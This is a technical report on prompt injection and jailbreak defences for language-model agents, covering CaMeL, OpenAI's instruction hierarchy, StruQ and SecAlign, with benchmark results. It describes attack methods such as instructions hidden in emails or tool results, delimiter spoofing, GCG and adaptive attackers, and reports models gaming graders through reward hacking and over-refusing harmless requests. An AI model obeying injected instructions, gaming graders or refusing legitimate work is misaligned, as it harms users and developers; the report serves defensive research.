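# Learned security mechanisms for transformer-based AI systems

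## Fixed rules, learned defences and the attacks both must stop

A large language model is a neural network that continues a passage of text by computing a probability for each possible next fragment, picking one, appending it and repeating. Developers turn these networks into assistants through further training, and increasingly connect them to tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a mailbox, searching the web, editing a file or making a payment. A model that calls tools in a loop until it finishes a task is called an agent. Almost all of these models are transformers, which process their instructions and the material they work on as a single stream of text. An attacker who can add text to that stream may therefore be able to give the model instructions too.

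Protections against this come in two kinds. A fixed rule-based control is a check in ordinary code or policy whose result doesn't depend on what the model has learned, such as a program that stops an assistant from emailing anyone outside the company. A learned defence relies on what a neural network has been trained to do or recognise, such as a network trained to spot suspicious emails. Fixed rules are older and better understood, and learned defences are left to handle the attacks that fixed rules don't stop.

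### How a transformer reads its input

A transformer does not work on words directly. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The network looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer an operation called attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it. From the vector at position $t$ the layer computes a query $q_t$, and from the vector at each position $s$ up to and including $t$ it computes a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$. What flows into position $t$ is a weighted average of the values:

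$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t} a_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad a_{ts}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. A token whose key closely matches the query gets a large weight. After the last layer, the vector at the final position gives the probabilities for the next token.

The formula has no term for who wrote the token at position $s$. A sentence from the user and a sentence from a stranger's web page go through the same multiplications. Chat systems put special markers between the developer's text, the user's text and the results of tools, but the markers are also tokens, and their effect depends on what the model learned about them in training. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) write in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that "everything is just text". Any token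 in the input can in principle influence every token of the output.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls this mixing of trusted and untrusted text the "original sin" of language models. He named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes commands that a visitor typed into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, but a transformer has no separate channel for data. Models often learn to treat a quoted order differently from a real one, but this is only a tendency, and an attacker can search for inputs on which it fails.

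### Who attacks whom

Anwar and colleagues sort the attacks by the parties involved. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do something that its developer trained it to refuse. In a direct prompt injection, the user attacks restrictions set by whoever built an application on top of the model, such as a shop whose assistant should discuss only orders and deliveries. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls a web page, file or other source that the model will read. The user is the victim and may never notice the attack.

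Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise an email about a change of meeting room, and the email's last line tells whoever summarises it to write in rhyme. If the assistant complies, it has followed an instruction from the sender, who had no authority to give one. This is a harmless indirect prompt injection. A sound assistant would treat the line as part of the email's content. The stakes depend on what else the assistant can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

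Trusted text is input from parties entitled to instruct the model, and untrusted text is input that the model should only read as data. The distinction is hard to apply cleanly because an agent often has to act on instructions it comes across, such as those in a tool's documentation. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise an entry in a software project's issue tracker, finds that the entry depends on another one, and reasonably summarises both. The paper distinguishes this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Trust also depends on what is being instructed. A user may be entitled to tell an assistant which email to summarise but not to lift the developer's restrictions.

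### What fixed rules do well

A permission might let the email assistant read the mailbox but not delete from it. An allow-list might name the only addresses the assistant can send to. An exact-match output check might block any outgoing message that contains a particular password. None of these controls depends on recognising an attack. For example, if the assistant has no means of deleting mail, no wording of an email can make it do so.

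Christodorescu and colleagues explain why security engineers value this. Conventional systems rest on a small trusted computing base, a set of components that behave predictably and that an attacker cannot influence, such as a processor feature that never executes anything stored in memory reserved for data. If a language model sits in that base, the guarantee becomes statistical. Willison considers 99% a failing grade in application security. A guard that is right 99% of the time is still wrong 1% of the time, and the attacker chooses the inputs. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, about 63%, and 300 attempts would raise that to about 95%.

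Simple rules are coarse, however. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on business use of the system described next, gives email as the example: once a company's *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) 

sandbox permits outgoing mail, it cannot tell an ordinary message from a plausible one that leaks private data. A finer rule has to look at each action and at where its contents came from.

### CaMeL: a plan, an interpreter and a policy

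Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such a system in 2025 and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They called it CaMeL, for "capabilities for machine learning". It starts from a design that Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had proposed two years earlier. A privileged model sees the user's request and decides what to do, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. In CaMeL the privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. For a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of tomorrow's meeting, the plan would look roughly like this:

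```
message = read_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

The privileged model writes these lines before anything opens the email. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs them. An instruction hidden in the email can reach the quarantined model, but that model can only fill in the variable `address` and cannot add a fourth line.

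It can still fill in the wrong address, a flaw in his design that Willison credits the DeepMind team with finding. To address this, CaMeL attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these tags as recording where a value came from and who may read it. Because `address` derives from `message`, it is also treated as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the tool, its arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for sending mail might allow only trusted recipients and ask the user about all others.

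*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states what this guarantees. Let $u$ be the user's request, $e$ the trusted tool descriptions, and $r$ everything the tools return while the agent runs. The plan $P$ depends only on $u$ and $e$, and the sequence of tool calls is $P(r)$. An attacker who controls part of $r$ can influence which existing branch of $P$ the agent takes, but cannot add a branch. This property is called control-flow integrity. CaMeL's full guarantee combines control-flow integrity with a stated policy enforced on every tool call, so it is only as strong as that policy. It does not ensure that the privileged model wrote a good plan.

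Most measurements of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking, plants injections in what its tools return, and records whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, included an adapted run of CaMeL's released code, in which the attacker succeeded in none of 629 attacked tasks. Utility, meaning how well a defended model still does its legitimate work, was much lower for CaMeL than for the rival. With no attack present, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks (about 30%), while the rival completed 59.

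That figure probably reflects the underlying model and the adapter as well as the design. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on the same benchmark as comparable to that of an undefended agent. *MetaPermit* (2026) may help explain the gap. It examined 5,581 runs in which CaMeL blocked the attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them the agent had made at most two tool calls, typically fetching the right information and then stopping. A stronger planner should do better, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their own extension of CaMeL lost less utility as models improved. CaMeL's extra computation depends less on such failures. For the median task, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent needed.

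The guarantee can also fail when one CaMeL agent delegates work to another, because text that the first agent tagged as untrusted can arrive as part of the second agent's trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a working example in which every agent kept its own guarantee but the system as a whole lost it. Average scores barely show this loss. On their benchmark, attack success fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and to 0.0% with an extension that carries the tags from one agent to the next.

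### Where the rules run out

Willison's main worry about CaMeL is that users must write and maintain its security policies, and that people who are constantly asked for approval start to approve everything. A developer can list an ordinary phone app's permissions once because the app does a fixed set of things. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has no such fixed purpose. If a user asks it to comment on one entry in an issue tracker, the right policy allows access only to that entry and its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary, the right policy changes, and by then the agent may have untrusted text in its context. A model could infer each policy from the request, but the policy would then be only as reliable as the model.

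Some gaps of this sort yield to better rules. CaMeL's policies look at one tool call at a time, so they have no natural way to demand that an agent close every incident ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues add a checker that examines the whole plan before it runs, against requirements such as

$$\text{Always}\big(\text{open}(ticket)\Rightarrow \text{Eventually}(\text{closed}(ticket))\big)$$

The checker approximates loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

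Other gaps come from the task itself. An agent cannot plan in advance if the user tells it to do whatever an email asks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, divided user requests into those that fix the action and all its details, those that fix the action but leave details to be read from a document, and those that leave the action itself open. Attacks on existing defences succeeded far more often in the last group. They add that typical requests are not fully specified, because people delegate to avoid spelling everything out. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a similar trade-off in a paper by eleven researchers, whose designs make agents more secure by preventing them from taking on arbitrary tasks.

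Fixed rules also need actions with a clear meaning. A policy can refer to the recipient of an email, but an agent that operates a computer through its screen mostly clicks at coordinates, and the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The agents' plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. The adapted system preserved control-flow integrity, but a false reading of the screen could still send the agent down the wrong branch of its own plan. Foerster and colleagues expect only probabilistic defences against this.

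The most fundamental limit of fixed rules is that they cannot detect harm that lies in the meaning of a text. CaMeL assumes the user is trusted, so it does not address jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and the harmful result may be a paragraph of prose with no tool call. A policy on recipients cannot detect a misleading summary. An exact-match check can find a known password but cannot reliably find dangerous advice, which can be worded in countless ways and in any language. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call filtering by words alone fragile for this reason. A defence that judges meaning needs a learned component, which brings back the 1% problem.

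In 2024, Anwar and colleagues asked how the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, could reliably take precedence over other inputs. They also asked whether a language model could have "privilege levels" like those in operating systems, and whether these could restrict instructions that an attacker plants in data. They thought one route might be to tag instructions and data separately and train the model to ignore orders in the data, but they doubted that it would reliably do so in new cases. They were also unsure whether Willison's two-model design would work in practice. CaMeL has since shown that separation outside the model can protect the order of an agent's actions, though the size of the trade-off varies widely. It leaves open whether a model can maintain the separation internally.

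### What it means to say that a defence holds

A claim that a defence works is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker's access. A white-box attacker can see the model's weights and internal values, while a black-box attacker can see only its inputs and outputs. Ma and colleagues define a weak but realistic attacker for their benchmark, who can write to at least one source the agent will read and can try repeatedly, but learns only whether each attempt worked. This attacker cannot see the weights and does not know which defence is running or what the user will ask.

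The attacker's budget matters as much, and so does how the attacker uses it. A static evaluation tests a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker changes its attempts in response to the defence. Ma and colleagues tested defences on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. A learned filter called PIGuard stopped every static attack, but the attack success rate rose to 28.0% once a black-box attacker could adapt with a small number of tries. This rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Of the five defences that had kept static attacks near zero on that agent, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, withstood the adaptive attacks. Zero successes in a static test are therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. This also applies to the 629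 attacks on CaMeL, although the argument from CaMeL's design provides further support.

The claim must also name the harm. Anwar and colleagues found that researchers counted jailbreaks in incompatible ways. Some checked whether the answer began with a set phrase, some used a trained classifier, and some read the answers themselves. Success rates measured in such different ways cannot be compared. Harm is easier to identify for agents because researchers can check, for example, whether a payment went to the attacker's account.

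Finally, the claim needs a figure for the remaining utility, and preferably for the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the defence wrongly blocks. *CT0* (2026) tested several guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks. One model-based guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but the agent completed 13 ordinary tasks instead of 23. With another guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 ordinary tasks. A fixed text-pattern rule stopped all 64 attacks, but under attack the agent completed 18 of its 64 assignments, compared with 42 without a guard.

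## Training a model to rank its sources: the instruction hierarchy and SecAlign

A developer can try to train a model to separate instructions from data by treating text differently depending on its source. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks the sources a model reads and trains the model to follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict. SecAlign, a method from researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta, divides the input into only two parts, instructions and data, and trains the model to ignore any instruction in the data. Both methods use fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Unlike CaMeL, neither needs a policy for each tool. However, nothing outside the model enforces the ranking, so its strength depends on what the model learned from the examples.

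### The operating-system analogy

The kernel is the core program of an operating system, with full control of the machine and of what all other programs may do. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode. A line on a stranger's web page could have as much control over the model as the developer's standing instructions.

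Their remedy was to give each type of message a privilege level. The system message, which the application's developer writes, ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier outputs, and tool results. The analogy with operating systems is limited, because they check privileges with ordinary code, while a language model has to learn in training what the markers between messages mean.

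Most lower-ranked instructions are harmless, and a model that ignored all of them would be useless. Wallace and colleagues therefore divide them into aligned and misaligned instructions. If the system message sets up a chatbot to sell cars, a user's request to answer in Spanish is aligned, and the model should comply. A request to sell a car for one dollar is misaligned. A request to explain an equation from fluid dynamics is also misaligned, because it is unrelated to the developer's instructions, even though it doesn't oppose them. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction and continue its task if it can, and otherwise refuse.

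### Building examples of agreement and conflict

For aligned instructions, Wallace and colleagues use a method they call context synthesis. A language model writes a request with several parts, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and splits it into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". The researchers put these pieces at different levels of the hierarchy, so the system message might ask for a poem and the user might add the language and length. The target answer is the one the model gives when the whole request is in the system message.

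For misaligned instructions they do the reverse, which they call context ignorance. They train the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For web browsing, for example, they started from transcripts in which a model searched the web and answered a question. A second model then added instructions to the search results. The researchers had trained this second model by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. It earned a high score by confusing the first model. The target answer remained the one from the original transcript.

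In some tasks, no instruction in the input text counts as aligned. If the developer asks for a translation, the model should translate everything it receives, including any orders. To get target answers for such tasks, the researchers gave a model an extra system message telling it to treat instructions in the text as data. They discarded the cases in which GPT-4 judged that the injection had still worked. They then removed the extra message and trained on the remaining answers, so that the model would learn to behave as if the message were always there.

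Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a copy fine-tuned without the hierarchy examples. Robustness improved most, by 63%, against attempts to extract the system message. They deliberately left jailbreaks, password extraction and injections through tools other than browsing out of the training data, but robustness to these also improved, by up to 34%. This suggests the model learned something more general than a list of attacks. Training also worked much better than writing the ranking into the system message.

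The training also led to some over-refusal, where the model refused or ignored harmless requests. The trained model did about as well as the comparison model on most tests of this, but worse on harmless questions about the system message and on harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected more training data to fix the over-refusal, but they also expected powerful attacks to keep working.

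GPT-3.5 Turbo is long obsolete and its scores are now mainly of historical interest, but one simplification in the 2024 training data still matters. The data treated every instruction found while browsing or using a tool as misaligned, which is a safe default for search results but doesn't suit an agent that has to follow a tool's documentation. Wallace and colleagues identified this as something to refine.

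### How OpenAI specifies and trains the hierarchy in 2026

OpenAI has since added a level. The system message now belongs to OpenAI, and a separate developer message ranks between it and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the policy as a formal rule. Write $\mathcal{B}_0$ for everything the model could possibly answer. Number the roles from the top down, and write $\mathcal{C}_i$ for the answers that would satisfy role $i$. Then

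$$\mathcal{B}_i=\begin{cases}\mathcal{B}_{i-1}\cap\mathcal{C}_i & \text{if that intersection is not empty,}\\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the developer asks for answers in a particular data format. After two steps, $\mathcal{B}_2$ contains every correctly formatted response that doesn't reveal the PIN. Some of these responses are in Spanish, so if the user asks for an answer in Spanish, the set shrinks to those. If the user instead asks for the PIN, no response in the set complies, so the set stays the same.

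The rule settles conflicts between instructions, but it doesn't fully specify which sources have the authority to give them. The email in the previous section asked for a summary in rhyme, which didn't conflict with anything the user wanted. Read literally, the formula makes only rhyming summaries acceptable, even though the sender had no right to ask for one. In the 2024 training data, any instruction in a web page counted as misaligned, which avoided this problem. Guo and colleagues describe tool results as untrusted, but a ranking by itself doesn't distinguish a source with low authority from one with none.

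Guo and colleagues give three reasons why it is difficult to train a model to follow the rule. A model may fail a test because the task was hard rather than because it followed the wrong source. If another language model grades the answers, the model in training may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. A model can also score well on secrecy tasks by refusing whenever the word "password" appears.

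Their tasks are therefore simple, and a short Python program checks whether each response complies. A high-ranking message might require that every response contain the word "kiwi", be valid JSON (a standard data format), or keep a PIN secret. Some tasks combine up to six such requirements. Others ask the model to find something in a message, such as the latest city it names, and print it in a strict format. The program depends only on the high-ranking message, so it stays valid whatever an attacker writes in lower-ranking messages.

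During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails drafts a lower-ranked message, tries it on the current version of the model, sees whether the Python check failed, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of tries. The model then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning favours the answers that pass. The attacker never changes, but its attacks get harder because it has to find messages that work on a steadily improving model. A last group of tasks guards against over-refusal by counting it as a failure when the model refuses requests that only look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the developer has said is not confidential.

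Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini this way. Across 16 benchmarks, average robustness, roughly the share of cases in which the model followed the higher-ranked instruction, rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal set of injections aimed at agents, the score rose from 0.44 to 1.00. Scores for conflicts between user and system messages improved from 0.84 to 0.95, but those for conflicts between developer and system messages stayed at 0.86. The model also lost some general quality. Its win rate in chat comparisons against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and a score meant to reflect users' taste in style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

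In a more demanding test, 127 paid people could revise their attacks after each failure and shared a cash bounty for breaking a task. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, despite making more attempts per task against the latter (about 52, compared with 33). Adding a second copy of the model to check each response for violations reduced the success rate against the trained model to 7.1%.

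When Guo and colleagues left out the over-refusal tasks, average robustness rose from 0.941 to 0.957. But the score for handling harmless lookalikes fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. This is probably the most useful result for anyone reading security scores, because the model more prone to over-refusal would have seemed better on robustness alone.

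OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes how the hierarchy governs an agent that operates a computer. OpenAI trained the models to follow both a platform-wide policy on high-risk actions and a policy in the developer's message on when to ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI can therefore change the platform-wide policy, and developers can adapt their own, without retraining the model.

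The card reports scores for resistance to known injections in tool outputs. On attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, scored 1.000. On a stronger set of attacks aimed at search and function calls, they scored 0.423 and 0.910. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update on newer versions of the models, again gives Sol 1.000 on connector attacks but has no separate score for the hierarchy as a whole. All of these scores are for known attacks, and the lower scores on the stronger set show how much the results depend on which attacks the evaluators know.

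In an August addition to the July card, OpenAI mentions a revision of its hierarchy tasks that makes the grading less ambiguous and harder to exploit. Grading therefore needed more work even though the approach was designed around objective checks. OpenAI now uses the revised tasks to test models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker covered in a later section.

### StruQ: separate inputs for instructions and data

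The Berkeley work began with the narrower problem of protecting applications that use a language model to apply a fixed instruction, such as "Is this email trying to sell me something?", to untrusted text. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares the usual practice of joining the instruction and the text into one string with old telephone networks, which sent control signals over the same line as the caller's voice. Callers could make free calls by blowing a toy whistle that sounded the right note. Telephone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel, and database designers fixed SQL injection in a similar way.

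StruQ, short for "structured queries", imitates this separation with a front end and a specially trained model. The front end is ordinary code that accepts the instruction and the data as two inputs. It marks where each begins with delimiters built from reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries used only for this purpose. Before combining the inputs, it removes anything from the data that would reproduce a delimiter, such as a fake instruction marker in an email.

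The filter is what this report calls a fixed rule-based control. It can ensure that every genuine delimiter comes from the application, but whether the model uses those delimiters, or mistakes other formatting for them, depends on training.

Chen and colleagues started from base models, which can continue text but haven't yet had training in following instructions. Usually that training rewards a model for following instructions wherever they appear, and the StruQ team regard this as one root of the problem. Their version mixes ordinary examples with examples that have an extra instruction in the data, and the target is always the answer to the instruction in the proper place. If $x$ is the whole input and $y_w$ is the target answer, training minimises

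$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}}=-\log p(y_w\mid x),$$

where $p(y_w\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to that answer.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the response followed the hidden instruction. With StruQ, it fell below 2% for hand-written attacks. Attacks that a computer optimised against the model succeeded more often. One method, in which a language model proposes and refines attempts, succeeded 97% of the time on an undefended Llama model and 9% of the time with StruQ. The success rate of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box method that uses the model's internal gradients to choose tokens, fell from 97% to only 58%. Training included neither method. Scores on a standard test of answer quality barely changed.

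OpenAI's hierarchy resembles StruQ with more levels, as the StruQ team point out. The important difference is how they treat harmless lower-ranked instructions. The hierarchy lets the model follow a user's request when it fits with the developer's instructions. StruQ trains the model to ignore all instructions in the data, which is simpler to teach and would also stop the rhyming summary.

### SecAlign: training on pairs of answers

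StruQ's loss rewards the right answer but has no term that penalizes the wrong one. This wouldn't matter in an image classifier with two classes, because raising the probability of "cat" lowers that of "dog". But a language model can produce so many answers that the right one can become more likely while the one an attacker wants stays about as likely as before. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue that this may be why StruQ failed against unfamiliar attacks. They propose showing the model both answers and training it to prefer the right one.

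In one example that the same group later published, the user asks for a recipe for a dish, and the data consists of the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer, $y_w$, is a recipe for an omelette, and the rejected answer, $y_l$, explains where yoga comes from. The subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser". No person has to judge which answer is better, because the rule about whose instructions count already determines this. A program can build thousands of these examples by pasting an instruction from one training example into the data of another.

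SecAlign trains on these examples with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers also use to teach models which of two answers people like better. For any answer $y$, let $r(y)$ be the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed since training began:

$$r(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The loss for one example is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,r(y_w)-\beta\,r(y_l)\big).$$

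Here $x$ is the input containing the injection, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The positive number $\beta$ sets how much a given shift away from the reference counts, and the logarithms are natural.

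Suppose the reference model gives the recipe a probability of 0.02 and the yoga answer 0.08. (Real answers have far smaller probabilities, since each is a product over many tokens, but only the ratios matter.) At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2\approx 0.693$. Now suppose that after some training the recipe has risen to 0.04 and the yoga answer has dropped to 0.01. With $\beta=0.1$, the expression in brackets is

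$$0.1\left(\log\frac{0.04}{0.02}-\log\frac{0.01}{0.08}\right)=0.1\,(0.693+2.079)\approx 0.277,$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.277)\approx 0.564$. A model that favoured the yoga answer four to one now favours the recipe four to one.

If the recipe had doubled in probability but the yoga answer had stayed at 0.08, StruQ's loss would still have fallen from 3.91 to 3.22, just as it did in the first case. The DPO loss would have fallen only to 0.659, so training would keep pushing the yoga answer down. With a larger $\beta$, smaller shifts are enough to reach the same loss. At $\beta=0.5$, the original change would bring the loss down to 0.223. One weakness of the DPO loss is that it can fall even if both answers become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster, because the loss depends on the gap between them.

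Chen and colleagues tested SecAlign on five models. Hand-written attacks never succeeded. Optimised attacks by attackers with white-box access succeeded less than 10% of the time in most cases, and always less than a quarter as often as they did against StruQ. On Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, the strongest attack they tried succeeded 8% of the time. They reported that each model's utility was similar before and after the security training.

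Hierarchy training has since adopted the idea of training on pairs of answers. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes two instructions for processing a text, runs a Python version of each, and uses the two outputs as the pair. The method works only for instructions a program can carry out, but developers don't need a language model to write the answers.

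### Meta-SecAlign and the last-sentence shortcut

The claim about utility did not hold up at a larger scale. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), which shares most of its authors with SecAlign, applied the original recipe to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. With no attack present, the undefended model completed 59.8% of the user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, while the version with SecAlign completed 6.2%.

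They traced a large part of this to the training examples, which all had an injection at the end of the data. At least two rules fit these examples equally well: ignore instructions in the data, or ignore an instruction in the final sentence of the input. But an agent's first input is usually a system message followed by the user's request, so a model following the second rule would ignore the request. In one logged case, a user asked for a rent payment to be adjusted according to a letter from the landlord, and a model trained only with injections at the end of the data returned an empty response.

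Meta-SecAlign changes the examples so that the second rule no longer works. It puts the injection at the start of the data in 45% of cases and at the end in another 45%. The remaining 10%, as in SecAlign, contain injections that imitate a new conversation turn, which have to come at the end. In a comparison that changed only the position, AgentDojo utility was 15.5% with all injections at the end and 84.5% with mixed positions. Most attack success rates stayed about the same.

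The other change is that the model being defended writes its own answers, whereas SecAlign took them from an older dataset written by an outdated OpenAI model. Before Meta-SecAlign training begins, the defended model answers the clean task to produce $y_w$ and the injected question alone to produce $y_l$. When Chen and colleagues instead used answers from GPT-5, a stronger model, AgentDojo utility fell to 57.7%, and attacks on SEP, a benchmark of instruction following, succeeded 36.2% of the time rather than 4.0%. They attribute this to the model spending its training on imitating another model's style, which has nothing to do with security.

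The table gives their results for Llama 3.3 70B. WASP tests agents that navigate websites, and InjecAgent tests agents that call tools. The attacks in the middle three rows were static. In the last row, the attacker ran GCG with white-box access.

| | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, user tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| WASP, user tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
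| AgentDojo, attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent, attacks that succeeded | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| SEP, attacks that succeeded | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| GCG, attacks that succeeded | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's 0% on AgentDojo is weak evidence in its favour, because an agent that hardly ever completes a task is also hard to misuse. The rise in utility from 59.8% to 84.5% also calls for caution. Chen and colleagues found that the undefended Llama model often produced no usable tool call or repeated itself in a loop, and that their training happened to remove both faults, for reasons they couldn't establish. On Qwen3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, successful attacks fell from 26.7% to 2.2% while utility fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%, which is a better guide to how much utility is normally lost with this method.

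Developers can adjust the strength of the defence after training. Chen and colleagues store the changes as a separate set of weights that they add to the original model and can scale up or down. A developer who needs more utility and less security can add these weights at partial strength.

The method also depends on the application putting each piece of text in the correct part of the input. It offers no protection when an agent must decide which source to trust, or when the user is the attacker. Chen and colleagues say that prompt injection remains unsolved, and the GCG result and the adaptive tests in a later section show that a determined attacker can still succeed.

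### What the tuned models learned

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), Li, Yu and colleagues looked for shortcuts of this kind in StruQ and the original SecAlign. They tested small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on inputs that contained no attack. In their main test, a prompt contained two unrelated exam questions and asked the model to answer both. A model that had learned to recognise injected instructions should have answered the second question about as often as the first.

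The table shows how often the models failed to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Li and colleagues call these failures refusals, but their count includes every response from which they could not extract an answer, even empty ones.

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
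| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The study's headline figure, 90.0% for Llama 3 with StruQ, is weaker evidence than it looks. In the Llama prompt format, the first question is in the user's message and the second is in the slot for untrusted data, where StruQ trains a model to ignore requests. The model should still have answered both questions, because the system message asked for both answers, but the test can't show whether the model reacted to the question's position or to its slot.

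The Mistral format puts both questions inside the same trusted instruction, so the slot can't explain the difference there. SecAlign still failed to answer the second question 89.6% of the time. In a follow-up with five questions per prompt, Mistral with StruQ answered far fewer questions from the second onwards, while the undefended model kept answering throughout. These results suggest that the cue is position. Comparisons within each defended model are the safest because, according to an appendix, the table's undefended figures came from questions asked one at a time.

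Li and colleagues also report that words common in attacks can trigger false refusals. Their figure of up to 50% is for LakeraGuard, a commercial filter that flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts containing such words. The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on a different task, asking each one to classify whether a prompt was an injection. Llama 3 misclassified 7.1% of the harmless prompts with trigger words as injections before any defence, 12.4% with StruQ and 15.9% with SecAlign. For Mistral, the rate rose from 2.7% to 15.0% with StruQ but fell to zero with SecAlign. This evidence is modest and mixed, and neither method trains a model for this task.

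Their third claim is that the defended models lose accuracy on topics absent from the security training. For example, Mistral's average accuracy over three exam benchmarks fell from 23.3% to 10.1% with SecAlign. But five of the six averages in this comparison match those from the two-question test, so the comparison probably isn't separate evidence. Even if it is, any damage from fine-tuning could cause a general loss of accuracy, such as the shorter answers Li and colleagues saw from the StruQ version of Llama 3.

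The finding about position is more solid than the rest, and the failures that SecAlign's developers found in agents support it. In both cases, the model learned at least partly where injections usually appeared in its training examples, although its developers meant to teach it who was entitled to give instructions. Ordinary security tests are unlikely to reveal this, because if the test attacks also come at the end of the data, a model can pass by ignoring the last sentence. The mistake shows only when a legitimate request appears where an attack usually would, or when an attack appears somewhere new.

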